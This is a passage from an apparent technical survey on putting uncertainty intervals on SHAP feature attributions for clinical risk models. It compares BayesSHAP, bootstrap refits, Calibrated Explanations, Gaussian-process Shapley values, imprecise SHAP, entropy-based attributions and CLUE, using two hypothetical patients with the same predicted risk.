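All the intervals for A and B assume that the model has the right form. For B, this means that each step up in the laboratory value adds the same amount to the log-odds, even at levels that almost no patient reaches. If the effect actually levelled off at 2 standard deviations above the mean, B's true risk would be about 1.5%, which is still inside the interval of 0.9% to 16.7%. With a hundred times as many similar patients, the standard error would fall to 0.08 and the interval would narrow to between 3.4% and 4.6%, which excludes the true risk. The bootstrap wouldn't reveal the error either if every refit used the same formula.

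Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show a similar failure in neural networks. They trained an ensemble on artificial data that, in one region, followed a rapidly changing curve with almost no noise. The networks all smoothed over the curve in the same way, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low and the method counted their shared error as random noise in the data. As with the medical images that all 50 networks got wrong, such an error can be detected only by comparing predictions with actual outcomes, and there are very few outcomes for patients like B.

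Effective sample size can also make an unusual patient appear to have plenty of support simply because the model predicts an extreme risk. If a patient has the same standard error as B in log-odds, 0.80, but a predicted risk of 0.1%, the effective sample size is about 1,560 instead of 41, although the evidence is no better. The formula gives a larger number because 1,560 patients with such a low risk would have only one or two cases between them. This is also why some patients in the study by Thomassen and colleagues had effective sample sizes above 60,000 in a dataset of 23,034. Showing the interval as well helps, but the interval depends on the same formula.

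The effective sample size also depends on which features the model includes. In the example from *Effective sample size*, adding shock to a model that used only age greatly reduced the effective sample size for patients in shock. The simpler model looked more certain about them because it grouped them with patients not in shock, whose risk is much lower. A developer who chose the model with the larger effective sample size would get a more precise estimate of the wrong risk. For this reason, *Effective sample size* questions whether the measure can be compared between models at all.

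## Putting uncertainty intervals on the attributions

An uncertainty interval can go around each bar of an attribution chart as well as around the prediction. If patient B's laboratory bar is +2.0 with an interval from 0.6 to 3.4, a doctor can see that the value raises B's risk but that the size of the increase is poorly known. The most common mistake with such intervals is to confuse noise from the explanation software's random sampling with uncertainty about the model. More computation reduces the sampling noise, but reducing uncertainty about the model requires more data or better assumptions.

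### Noise in the explanation

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP measure the sampling noise. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, built them on LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear model instead of averaging over orderings. Both methods make altered copies of the case, called perturbations, and assume that the model's output y for a perturbation z is

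y = φ·z + ε

where φ lists the attributions and ε is the error of the linear approximation. Bayesian regression then gives a distribution for each attribution, and the middle 95% of it forms the interval.

Slack and colleagues prove that these intervals shrink to zero as the number of perturbations grows. The variance is inversely proportional to that number, so halving an interval takes about four times as many perturbations. For one defendant in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, it was unclear which feature mattered most after 100 perturbations, but clear after 2,000. The method can also estimate how many more perturbations it needs to reach a chosen interval width. For images of the digit 4, that number ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the width.

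The intervals measure sampling noise fairly well. Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and checked how often they contained the attribution computed from 10,000. Across two tabular datasets and 11 groups of images, BayesLIME's intervals contained it 91% to 97% of the time, and BayesSHAP's 88% to 98%.

But the test used the same trained model throughout, so it doesn't measure how well the training data support that model. BayesSHAP would give B the same intervals at the two hospitals with identical coefficients. With enough perturbations, the laboratory bar would be 2.0 with almost no interval around it. A developer who displays such an interval should label it as computational, or run the software until the interval is too small to matter.

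### Refitting the model and recomputing the bars

To include uncertainty about the model, a developer can refit it many times and explain each version:

1. Refit the model to a bootstrap sample, repeating the whole model-building process, or draw a version of it from a Bayesian posterior.
2. Compute the patient's attributions for this version, with the same reference set and the same sampled orderings each time.
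3. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of each feature's attributions form its interval, and the middle 95% of the base values form another.

The reference set has to stay the same for every version of the model because attributions are measured from an average over that set. If each version used its own bootstrap sample as the reference set, the average would change along with the model, and the interval would combine the effects of both changes. Using the same feature orderings for every version limits the noise from sampling them, and computing exact SHAP values removes it.

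For a logistic model on the log-odds scale, a shortcut gives nearly the same answer. The standard error of an attribution is the coefficient's standard error times the distance between the patient's value and the mean. The table shows B's intervals for two models with the same coefficients. In the first, every coefficient has a standard error of 0.18, as assumed earlier. In the second, the standard error is 0.194 for the laboratory value and 0.10 for age and body-mass index, perhaps because many training patients never had the laboratory test.

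| Feature | B's attribution | Interval, first model | Interval, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory value | +2.0 | 0.59 to 3.41 | 0.48 to 3.52 |
| Age | −1.5 | −2.03 to −0.97 | −1.79 to −1.21 |
| Body-mass index | −0.5 | −0.85 to −0.15 | −0.70 to −0.30 |

Both models give B a risk of 4%, with an interval from about 1% to 17%. The second model estimates the effects of age and body-mass index much more precisely, but only the intervals on the bars show this. No interval on the bars includes zero in either model, so the evidence supports the direction of every bar.

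Because patient A is average on every feature, all three bars are 0 in every refit, and their intervals have no width. This doesn't make A's risk certain, because all the uncertainty is in the base value. If the training set were so small that the base value had a standard error of 0.80, A's risk would be as uncertain as B's, but the bars would look the same as before. The chart should therefore include an interval for the base value. (On the probability scale, A's bars aren't zero, and they would vary between refits.)

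### Why separate intervals don't add up to one for the prediction

In the first model, adding up all the lower ends and all the upper ends, including the base value, gives an interval of 0.3% to 33% for B's risk, about twice as wide as the correct one. Adding the ends this way is correct only if every error is as large as its interval allows and all the errors push the risk in the same direction.

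Adding the variances instead works only if the errors are unrelated. In general,

variance of the predicted log-odds = sum of the variances + 2 × sum of the covariances

where the sums cover the base value and all the attributions. Suppose that the errors in B's laboratory and age coefficients have a correlation of +0.8. B's two bars point in opposite directions, so the errors partly cancel, and the risk interval narrows to between 1.4% and 11%. With a correlation of −0.8, it widens to between 0.6% and 22%. The interval on each bar is the same in both cases. Software should therefore calculate the prediction's interval from the total in each refit, where any correlations are already present.

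Comparing two bars requires the same care. The laboratory value has the largest attribution for B, but its interval overlaps with that of age. To check the ranking, a developer can count the refits in which the laboratory bar is longer. This happens in about 74% of refits when the errors are unrelated, and in about 83% when they have a correlation of +0.8. For decision trees, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* that the ends of two separate intervals may come from different versions of the model. They recommend an interval for the difference between the two attributions.

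All these intervals depend on the refits. As the tests of effective sample size showed, the bootstrap can be accurate for logistic regression and far off for a random forest. If the bootstrap estimate of how much a forest's predictions vary is wrong, the intervals on the bars are suspect too.

### Calibrated Explanations

Refitting requires the training data and a lot of computing time. Calibrated Explanations needs only the trained model and a separate set of labelled cases. Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Calibrated Explanations*, describe the method and a quicker variant. For a yes/no outcome, it works as follows:

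1. Compute the patient's Venn-Abers interval from the calibration cases. If it runs from p(low) to p(high), the calibrated probability is p = p(high) / (1 − p(low) + p(high)).
2. Change one feature systematically, keeping the others as they are. Calibrate the prediction for each altered copy, and average the calibrated probabilities and the two ends of their intervals.
3. Subtract the average probability from p. The result is the feature's weight.
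4. Subtract the two averaged ends from p to get the interval for the weight.
5. Repeat this for every feature, and attach a condition to each weight, such as "laboratory value above 2".

The weights don't add up the way SHAP values do. Because the method changes one feature at a time, it can also miss features that substitute for each other, as in the "1 OR 1" example.

B's earlier Venn-Abers interval was 4.0% to 4.5%, which gives a calibrated probability of about 4.5%. Resetting B's laboratory value to the average lowers the model's score to about 0.6%. If 6 of 1,000 calibration cases around that score had cancer, this altered copy of B has an interval of 0.60% to 0.70% and a calibrated probability of 0.70%. The laboratory value's weight is therefore about 3.8 percentage points, with an interval from 3.76 to 3.86.

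This interval is very narrow, partly because step 4 treats B's own calibrated probability as exact. If that probability could also vary between 4.0% and 4.5%, the weight could be anywhere from 3.3 to 3.9 points. A larger problem is that the calculation uses only scores and outcomes, so the interval would be the same whether the laboratory coefficient had a standard error of 0.18 or 0.018.

Löfström and colleagues write that a Venn-Abers interval must contain the true probability. This probability can't be a patient's true risk, because patients with the same score can have different true risks.

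Although A and B have the same prediction interval, the intervals on their weights can differ because changing A's laboratory value leads to different scores than changing B's. But the width of each weight interval depends on how many calibration cases have those scores, and almost all of those cases have ordinary laboratory values. A difference between the two charts would therefore not reflect the shortage of patients like B.

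The fast version alters the calibration cases instead of the patient's values, and does this only once, during setup. For each feature, it scrambles that feature's values or adds noise to them, then builds a new calibrator from the results. The feature's weight is the difference between the patient's ordinary calibrated probability and the probability from that feature's calibrator. On 25 datasets, an explanation took 0.002 seconds on average, compared with 0.220 for the original method. But each of these calibrators uses only the patient's score. As Löfström and colleagues describe the algorithm, A and B would therefore get the same weight and interval for every feature, even a laboratory value that is average for A and extreme for B.

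Löfström and colleagues also measured how much the weights change when the model is refitted. On 31 datasets with numerical outcomes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they repeatedly drew new training and calibration sets and refitted the model. For the median dataset, the weight of the most important feature had a standard deviation of about 0.05 for Calibrated Explanations, compared with 0.01 for SHAP and 0.006 for the fast version. The fast version's figure is less impressive than it looks because, with numerical outcomes, it gives every case weights of the same relative sizes, which leaves little about the individual case to vary. The researchers didn't use the refits to check whether the intervals were wide enough to contain this variation.

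### Stochastic Shapley values for Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model, so every prediction has a distribution instead of a single value. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts predictions with fixed weights, so the attributions also have a joint normal distribution. Their means are the bars, their variances give the intervals, and their covariances show how the errors in different bars are related. Researchers call these attributions stochastic Shapley values.

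A method from 2023, GP-SHAP, computes them approximately. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, found an exact algorithm for models that are sums of separate parts. With two features, such a model is

f = constant + f(age) + f(smoking) + f(age, smoking)

where the last part is the interaction, and every part except the constant averages to zero over the population. Each feature receives its own part and an equal share of its interactions, so the attribution for age is f(age) + ½ f(age, smoking). Its variance is

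Var[f(age)] + ¼ Var[f(age, smoking)] + Cov[f(age), f(age, smoking)]

With 20 features, each feature belongs to more than 500,000 parts, too many to handle one at a time. The algorithm instead uses a shortcut for sums of products. For three numbers, for example, ab + ac + bc is half the difference between (a + b + c)² and a² + b² + c². The model measures how similar two patients are on each feature and multiplies these similarities to get the similarity for an interaction, so the shortcut can add up all interactions of a given size at once.

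The time needed to compute one explanation grows with the number of training cases and the square of the number of features. In a test with 22 features, the exact algorithm took 0.62 seconds, while direct calculation took more than 2,600 seconds for the means alone. Training the model is often harder because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of cases, so Mohammadi and colleagues used a standard approximation for that step.

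This method separates A from B for the right reason, which is how similar each patient is to the training cases. The variance of an attribution starts at the value set by the model's prior assumptions, and the algorithm subtracts more from it when the patient is more similar to those cases. Many training cases have laboratory values near A's, so the algorithm subtracts a lot and A's interval is narrow, but hardly any have values near B's, so B's interval stays almost as wide as the prior allows.

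B's laboratory bar would probably also be much shorter than +2.0, and the prediction would no longer be 4%, because in the kind of Gaussian process that Mohammadi and colleagues used, a feature's estimated effect fades towards zero far from the data. How quickly it fades depends on the model's assumption about how smooth the effect is, so the intervals are only as reliable as that assumption. For yes/no outcomes, the distribution is also no longer exactly normal, so developers usually have to approximate it.

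Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate the intervals with a model that predicts the energy needs of buildings. For one building, two features have similar average attributions, but one attribution is much more uncertain than the other. They also sample from the joint distribution to estimate the probability that one feature matters more than another, which is the same calculation as counting B's refits. Their accuracy tests used simulated data to check whether the method ranks the features that matter above those that don't. These tests didn't check the intervals, because the ranking uses only the means.

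### Intervals from sets of probabilities

A model trained on few cases could return a range of probabilities instead of one. Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov (2021), in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions*, turn such ranges into intervals on the attributions. They replace each predicted probability p with the range

(1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε, where ε = s/(n + s)

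Here n is the number of training cases, and s is a small number that controls how cautious the result is. With s = 2, a prediction of 4% becomes an interval of 3.98% to 4.38% for a model trained on 500 patients, and an interval within 0.01 points of 4% for one trained on 40,000. Imprecise SHAP can therefore distinguish the two hospitals, but it can't tell the predictions for A and B apart, because n counts all the training cases rather than only those similar to the patient.

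Unlike ordinary SHAP values, imprecise SHAP attributions measure how much closer revealing each feature brings the average prediction to the final one. In the three-feature example with a base value of 3% and a final prediction of 4%, revealing age first moves the average to 5%. SHAP assigns this step +2 points, but imprecise SHAP assigns it 0 because the average is one point away from 4% both before and after. With the ranges for 500 patients, this step's contribution could be anywhere from −0.8 to +0.8 points.

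The method finds the smallest and largest contribution for every subset of features and averages them into an interval. It then removes values that no possible total would allow. For outcomes with several classes, the method solves a set of small optimisation problems for each subset, while for a yes/no outcome it uses a direct formula. In both cases, the number of subsets doubles with each added feature.

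Utkin and colleagues show examples but don't test how often the intervals are right. Most examples use ε = 0.15, which is very cautious. For one dataset with 210 records, that value corresponds to an s of about 37, whereas Zhu and colleagues report that the usual recommendation is 1 or 2.

The newer method by Zhu and colleagues uses local counts instead. A decision tree sorts patients into groups called leaves and predicts the outcome rate in each leaf. The method keeps the tree's structure fixed and adds s imaginary patients whose outcomes are unknown. If m of them land in a leaf with N real patients, n of whom had the outcome, the rate there can range from n/(N + m) to (n + m)/(N + m). SHAP values are weighted sums of the leaf rates, so these ranges give intervals on the bars. The cautious version places the imaginary patients wherever they widen the interval most.

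This can separate two patients who both have a prediction of 4%. In a hypothetical example, a leaf with 1 cancer among 25 patients has a range of 3.7% to 11.1%, while a leaf with 100 among 2,500 has a range of 4.00% to 4.08%. But it might not detect the problem with B. If the tree's highest split on the laboratory value is at 1.5 standard deviations, B shares a leaf with all otherwise similar patients above that point. That leaf could be large, and so have a narrow range, even though nobody else in it has a value as extreme as B's.

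Zhu and colleagues applied the method to a patient whom a tree classified as non-diabetic, mainly because of low blood glucose (attribution −0.137) and a low body-mass index (−0.130). Under the cautious version, the intervals for the sizes of these two attributions overlapped (0.133 to 0.141 and 0.122 to 0.135), but both were well above the intervals for all other features. The method could therefore identify the top two features but not their order.

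### Do the intervals contain what they should?

A 95% interval should contain the correct value in about 95% of cases. For sampling noise, the correct value is the attribution after unlimited computation. The intervals from BayesLIME and BayesSHAP come close to this standard. For uncertainty about the model, the correct value is the attribution that a model with the true risks would give. None of the published tests described here, including those from 2025 and 2026, measures how often an interval for a single patient contains that value.

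Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing whether their intervals are accurate. They refitted each model to 100 bootstrap samples and compared the width of their intervals with the range of attributions across the refits. This comparison can show whether the less stable attributions get wider intervals, but not whether the intervals are wide enough, because the widths could correlate perfectly with the ranges and still all be ten times too small.

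A simple calculation suggests these ranges are often too narrow. Suppose the true risk in a leaf is 4% and both imaginary patients land there. The range contains the true risk in about 74% of samples with 25 real patients, but in only about 8% with 2,500. This is because the range shrinks in proportion to the number of patients, while sampling error shrinks only with the square root of that number. The ranges in imprecise SHAP narrow in the same way. Zhu and colleagues don't promise 95% coverage, since they define s as the number of uncertain observations the explanation should tolerate. But a doctor who sees a narrow band around a bar is likely to read it as a confidence interval.

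*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) provides confidence intervals, valid in large samples, for the average size of a feature's attributions across a population. Developers often use this average to select features. Patients like B are so rare that they hardly affect it, so the average can be estimated precisely even when B's own attribution is very uncertain.

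Until such tests exist, developers can run their own with simulated data. They choose a realistic formula for the true risks, generate many training sets from it, and compute each patient's intervals from each set. They then count how often the intervals contain the attributions computed from the formula itself with the same reference set. The formula should include effects that the model doesn't assume, such as a laboratory value whose effect levels off. Developers should also count separately for patients with extreme values, because coverage can be 95% over all patients but much lower for the few who resemble B.

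## Attributing the uncertainty itself to features

An interval around a bar shows how precisely the model estimates that feature's contribution to the risk. A developer can also make a second chart that explains the uncertainty. For this chart, the software computes SHAP values for a measure of uncertainty instead of the predicted risk. The bars show which features make this prediction more or less uncertain than the average prediction.

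Whether the second chart can separate patients A and B depends on the measure. The most common choice is predictive entropy, which for a yes/no outcome with predicted risk p is

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A risk of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, and a risk of 4% has 0.24 bits. Entropy depends only on the risk p, so A and B both have 0.24 bits.

### Attributing the entropy of a 4% prediction

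Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, adapted the SHAP procedure to entropy. When only the features in the set S are revealed, the value is the average entropy over the possible values of the hidden features:

v(S) = average of H(revealed values, hidden values)

A case's bars then sum to its entropy minus the average entropy of the reference set. In the population used earlier to compare the two scales, that average is 0.31 bits. The table shows the result for A and B next to their ordinary SHAP values.

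| Feature | A: risk (points) | A: entropy (bits) | B: risk (points) | B: entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory value | −0.5 | −0.01 | +11.7 | +0.31 |
| Age | −2.0 | −0.04 | −11.2 | −0.29 |
| Body-mass index | −0.5 | −0.01 | −3.4 | −0.09 |
| Sum (before rounding) | −3.0 | −0.06 | −3.0 | −0.06 |

The sums are equal, as they must be for two patients with the same predicted risk. B's entropy bars are also nearly proportional to the risk bars. Below 50%, entropy rises with risk, so a feature that raises the predicted risk nearly always raises the entropy too. B's laboratory bar would still be +0.31 if data from a million patients had confirmed the coefficient, because the entropy depends only on the predicted risk and not on how precisely the coefficient was estimated.

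Above a predicted risk of 50%, a risk factor lowers the entropy instead of raising it. A factor that moves a patient from 90% to 96% lowers the entropy from 0.47 to 0.24 bits, so an entropy chart would show a dangerous finding as reducing uncertainty.

### Where B's epistemic uncertainty comes from

The variance of the predicted log-odds does separate the two patients. In the first of the two models from the previous section, it is 0.010 for A and 0.634 for B. If the errors in the coefficients are unrelated, each feature contributes

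(patient's distance from the mean)² × (standard error of the coefficient)²

The table applies this to B for both models, which have the same coefficients but different standard errors.

| Source | First model: variance | Share | Second model: variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory value | 0.518 | 82% | 0.602 | 93% |
| Age | 0.073 | 12% | 0.023 | 3% |
| Body-mass index | 0.032 | 5% | 0.010 | 2% |
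| Base value | 0.010 | 2% | 0.010 | 2% |
| Total | 0.634 | | 0.645 | |

In the second model, 93% of the variance comes from the unusual laboratory value. If the developers knew the laboratory coefficient exactly, B's interval would shrink from 0.9%–16.7% to 2.7%–5.9%. Knowing the other two coefficients exactly would shrink it only to 0.9%–16.2%. To make B's prediction more certain, the hospital therefore needs outcomes from more patients with laboratory values far from the mean. Repeating B's test wouldn't help if the first measurement was accurate.

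These shares are harder to interpret when the errors are correlated. With the earlier correlation of +0.8 between the errors in the laboratory and age coefficients, the total variance in the first model falls to 0.323. The Shapley procedure divides the effect of this correlation equally between the two features, which gives the laboratory value a share of 112% and age a share of −26%. Age has a negative share because the error in its coefficient offsets part of the error in the laboratory coefficient. A pie chart would be unsuitable because it cannot show negative shares.

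The attributions also depend on the reference point. The shares above compare B with a patient who is average on every feature. If the software instead starts from the population's average variance, which is 0.107 in the first model, B's laboratory bar is +0.486, and A has three bars of −0.032. A's bars are negative because A is exactly average, which makes the prediction more certain than usual.

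### Guarantees and tests for the entropy method

Entropy is more informative when the outcome is a quantity. Watson and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is normally distributed with mean X and standard deviation Z. Ordinary SHAP values assign everything to X, although Z determines how far the outcome is likely to be from the prediction. Attributing the entropy instead assigns everything to Z. A yes/no outcome doesn't allow this separation, because the risk alone determines the spread of possible outcomes.

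Watson and colleagues also prove that, for several of their value functions, adding a feature to a given set of other features leaves the value unchanged for every case if and only if the outcome is independent of that feature, given the others. The proof doesn't cover the value function in the table for A and B, which they used in all their experiments. The result can't hold for that function, because in their own example the outcome depends on X but X gets no entropy attribution. A feature without an entropy bar may therefore still matter a great deal for the prediction.

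A second guarantee gives a range for each feature's attributions. If the developer computes the attributions on cases the model did not see in training, a 90% range will contain the next case's attribution at least 90% of the time, provided the new case comes from the same population. This range describes how attributions vary between patients, but doesn't show whether a particular patient's attribution is accurate.

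For classifiers, Watson and colleagues let the user choose between total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They estimate all three from a set of models, such as the trees of a random forest:

- total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction
- aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the models' separate entropies
- epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part

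Someone who wants to know how well supported a 4% prediction is should attribute the epistemic part of its uncertainty to the features. Watson and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to do this for pairs of similar handwritten digits. In their examples, the upper loop of a 9 reduced the epistemic uncertainty and the odd angle of an 8 increased it. They judged these results by eye, and dropout can miss the epistemic uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data.

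Their strongest test used simulated data with ten features, five that determined the average outcome and five that determined how noisy it was. With 2,000 training cases, attributions for the noise were close to zero for the five features that didn't affect it. In a second version, they trained on 5,000 cases and deleted half of the feature values. The chance that a feature affecting the noise ranked above one that didn't was still 0.682, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The noise in this test is aleatoric, so the results don't show whether the method finds features with too little training data.

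Another test added a small amount of noise to one feature in four real datasets. The altered feature received large attributions, some positive and some negative. A negative attribution here means that the corrupted value made the model more confident, so a reassuring bar in an entropy chart can be a sign of a data problem.

### Searching for a version of the case that the model is sure about

CLUE, short for Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations, changes the case until the model becomes more certain. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress cases and reconstruct them. The search runs over the compressed versions z to find the one that minimises

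uncertainty of the prediction for the decoded case + distance between the decoded case and the original

Searching among decoded cases makes a realistic result more likely. The explanation is the set of features that differ between the original and the result. For tabular data, the display highlights a numerical feature only if it changes by at least 15 percentile points.

The changes CLUE makes also depend on which measure of uncertainty it reduces. If it reduces entropy, it can lower B's laboratory value to the average, which brings the risk down to 0.6% and the entropy to 0.05 bits. Making A two standard deviations younger has the same effect, even though A's prediction is already well supported. If CLUE instead reduces the variance of the log-odds, it has almost nothing to change for A but would move B's laboratory value towards the average.

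Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on artificial data from a known generator, so they could check whether its changes removed real uncertainty. They compared it with a method that replaces selected features with plausible values. For epistemic uncertainty, CLUE better balanced removing uncertainty with staying close to the original on handwritten digits and wine data. The replacement method did better on credit data and on a dataset with only four features, and the two tied on COMPAS. CLUE's advantage is therefore less clear for a small medical table than for images.

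They also ran a user study with machine-learning graduate students, ten for each method. Participants saw one case that the model was uncertain about and one that it was certain about, and then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated the certain case, compared with 62% when other people had chosen it, 62% when it was picked at random, and 53% when it came from a simple linear approximation. CLUE therefore helped people predict when the model would be uncertain, but the study didn't test whether they made better decisions about the cases themselves.

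A search gives only one possible change, so a user may miss others. *δ-CLUE* (2021) instead returns a varied set of changes, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a method for summarising explanations across many cases.

The medical system by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, needs no search, because each feature's reconstruction error serves as the explanation. B's laboratory value would probably have a large error. But a feature can also have a large error because it is naturally hard to reconstruct, and these errors can't be converted into an interval for the risk.

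### Tracing the uncertainty of an image to its pixels

Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, attribute an image classifier's entropy to individual pixels. They start from an older method, integrated gradients, which moves gradually from a reference image to the actual one. At each step, it measures how much each pixel's change affects the output. With a straight path, pixel i receives

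(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × average slope of H with respect to pixel i along the path

where x⁰ is the reference image. The attributions sum to H(x) − H(x⁰).

The usual reference is a black image. Black pixels in the actual image then get no attribution, because they don't change along the path from the reference to the actual image. The path also passes through images unlike anything in the training data. Perez and colleagues instead use an autoencoder to find a similar image that the model puts in the same class with almost no entropy. Their path runs through realistic images, and the attributions add up to nearly all of the original image's entropy.

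The methods were compared by blurring the pixels that each one ranked as most responsible for the uncertainty. The table shows how much of the entropy was removed by blurring up to 5% of the image's information.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Smiles in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Path through generated images | 87% | 32% |
| Straight path from a similar, certain image | 87% | 18% |
| Straight path from a plain image | 51% | 8% |
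| CLUE | 29% | 3% |
| LIME | 2% | 1% |

The choice of reference image explains most of the improvement on digits, and the generated path adds a large further gain on photographs. Stronger blurring made every method look worse. CLUE proposes a complete altered image rather than a ranking of pixels, so this is also not quite the test it was designed for.

These scores are for total entropy, which Perez and colleagues also show how to divide into aleatoric and epistemic parts. For a patient, a reference with almost no entropy and the same predicted class would be someone with a cancer risk close to zero. The attributions for A and B would each add up to about 0.24 bits and would again mostly show how the risk rose from zero to 4%.

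### Interval widths and several outcomes

For numerical outcomes, a developer can attribute the width of a conformal prediction interval to individual features. In *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025) train a separate model for every subset of features and record the width of each model's interval. Suppose a hospital predicts how long patients will stay. The interval is 10 days wide with no features, 8 with age, 7 with a laboratory value, and 6 with both. Averaging each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be added gives −1.5 days for age and −2.5 days for the laboratory value, which add up to the total reduction of 4 days. A negative attribution means that the feature narrows the interval on average.

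The standard conformal method gives every patient an interval of the same width, so attributing that width to features gives the same result for every patient. For the attributions to differ, the developer needs a version that estimates how much the outcome varies for each kind of patient. Even then, a wide interval may reflect ordinary variation between patients rather than a lack of data. The method also doesn't apply to yes/no outcomes.

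Training all the models takes a lot of time, since 12 features require 4,096 of them. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore also sample the orderings, which made the calculation about ten times as fast in a test with 16 features and 1,000 orderings. They can also attribute the upper or lower end of the interval instead of its width. Someone preparing for a flood, for example, may care mainly about which features raise the highest plausible water level.

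Some models predict several related quantities, such as the demand for hospital beds on each of the next few days. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, published in September, attribute the entropy of such predictions at three levels:

| Level | Uncertainty that the method attributes |
|---|---|
| Marginal | Each day's demand separately |
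| Sequential | Each day's demand, once the demand on earlier days is known |
| Joint | Demand on all days together |

For every feature, the sequential attributions add up to the joint attribution. The sum of the marginal attributions minus the joint attribution shows how much the feature strengthens or weakens the dependence between days.

In a simulation with four outcomes, one feature affected only the correlation between them. Its marginal attributions were zero, but at the sequential level it had the largest negative attribution. Koenen and colleagues also compared two forecasting models on electricity data. The models had similar average errors (0.127 and 0.13), but dependence between time steps accounted for much more of the attributions in one than in the other. Their two estimation methods disagreed considerably for that model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

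A lower joint entropy doesn't always make planning easier. Suppose demand on each of two days has a standard deviation of 1, and a feature raises the correlation between the days from 0 to 0.9. The joint entropy falls by 1.2 bits, because demand on the second day is now much easier to predict from demand on the first. But the variance of the total demand rises from 2 to 3.8, so a manager who has to order supplies for both days at once is less certain about how much to order.

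Koenen and colleagues state that their method attributes either kind of uncertainty, aleatoric or epistemic, to features. Separating the two requires a model that already estimates them separately.

### Does entropy separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a model that returns a single probability effectively treats it as exact, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero. The usual solution is to start with a distribution over possible risks and split the entropy as Watson and colleagues do. The epistemic part is the mutual information introduced earlier. The table shows the result for A and B, using the standard errors of 0.10 and 0.80.

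| Measure (bits) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Total: entropy of the average risk | 0.243 | 0.295 |
| Aleatoric: average entropy over the plausible risks | 0.243 | 0.273 |
| Epistemic: the difference | 0.0003 | 0.021 |

B's total is now higher than A's because averaging over the plausible risks raises B's prediction to 5.2%. A patient whose risk was known to be exactly 5.2% would have the same total.

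Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of this division but dispute what the parts mean. One objection is that the aleatoric estimate depends on how much training data the model has had. If B's true risk is 4%, the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0.242 bits, not the estimated 0.273. With more data, the estimate would move towards 0.242, although by definition more data can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Part of an "aleatoric" bar can therefore come from a shortage of training cases.

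Wimmer and colleagues also object to mutual information as a measure of ignorance. Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly over every risk from 0% to 100%. Another assigns a 50% probability to a risk of exactly 0% and a 50% probability to a risk of exactly 100%. Both have a total entropy of 1 bit, but mutual information is 0.28 bits for the first model and 1 bit for the second. They argue that the first model represents greater ignorance and should get the highest possible score.

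However, mutual information ranks the two models correctly by its own definition. Learning the true risk would remove all uncertainty about the outcome in the second model. In the first, the true risk might turn out to be 50%, which would leave the outcome as uncertain as before. The dispute is partly about whether epistemic uncertainty should mean this reduction in uncertainty or ignorance of the true risk. Watson and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but keep the traditional division because it is widely used.

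The choice affects the attributions. Rewritten for the log-odds scale, the earlier approximation for mutual information (in natural-log units) is

½ × p(1 − p) × (variance of the predicted log-odds)

so, like the effective sample size, it also depends on the risk. Suppose B has an additional protective factor that lowers the log-odds by 2, and the developers know its effect exactly. The risk falls from 4% to 0.6%, and the mutual information falls by about 85%, although the laboratory coefficient is just as uncertain as before. The chart would credit the protective factor with reducing epistemic uncertainty. In percentage points, this is fair, because B's interval narrows from 0.9%–16.7% to 0.1%–2.6%. But someone who wants to know how well the data support the model for patients like B should attribute the variance of the log-odds, which doesn't change.

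Developers can also test an attribution method by deliberately increasing epistemic uncertainty. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller and Chiaburu (2026) propose a property called conveyance, which a method has if a controlled increase in epistemic uncertainty reliably shows up in its feature attributions. A hospital could remove most training patients with high laboratory values, refit the model, and check whether B's laboratory bar grows. Schiller and Chiaburu tried eight quality measures on tabular and image data and concluded that no single one is enough, so passing this test alone wouldn't show that the bars are right.

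### Reading added uncertainty as added risk

A chart that explains uncertainty can look exactly like one that explains risk. In the second model, B's age lowers the log-odds by 1.5 but contributes 3% of the variance. Body-mass index also lowers the risk while adding variance. A doctor who mistook the variance chart for an ordinary attribution chart would see three reasons to suspect cancer, although age and body-mass index are reasons to expect a lower risk.

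The laboratory value raises both B's estimated risk and its uncertainty, so readers could mistake its 93% share of the variance for a sign that the risk is probably much higher than 4%. But the coefficient could be too large as well as too small, and half of B's distribution lies below 4%. The label "most of the doubt about this estimate, in either direction, comes from the unusual laboratory value" would make this clearer than "laboratory value adds uncertainty".

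The meaning of the sign also differs between methods. Both Watson and colleagues and Koenen and colleagues use a positive value for a feature that makes a prediction more uncertain than average. In *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), which explains the uncertainty of game-playing systems, a positive value means that seeing the feature makes the system more certain. A developer who switches between such methods without changing the chart's legend would mislabel the direction of every bar.

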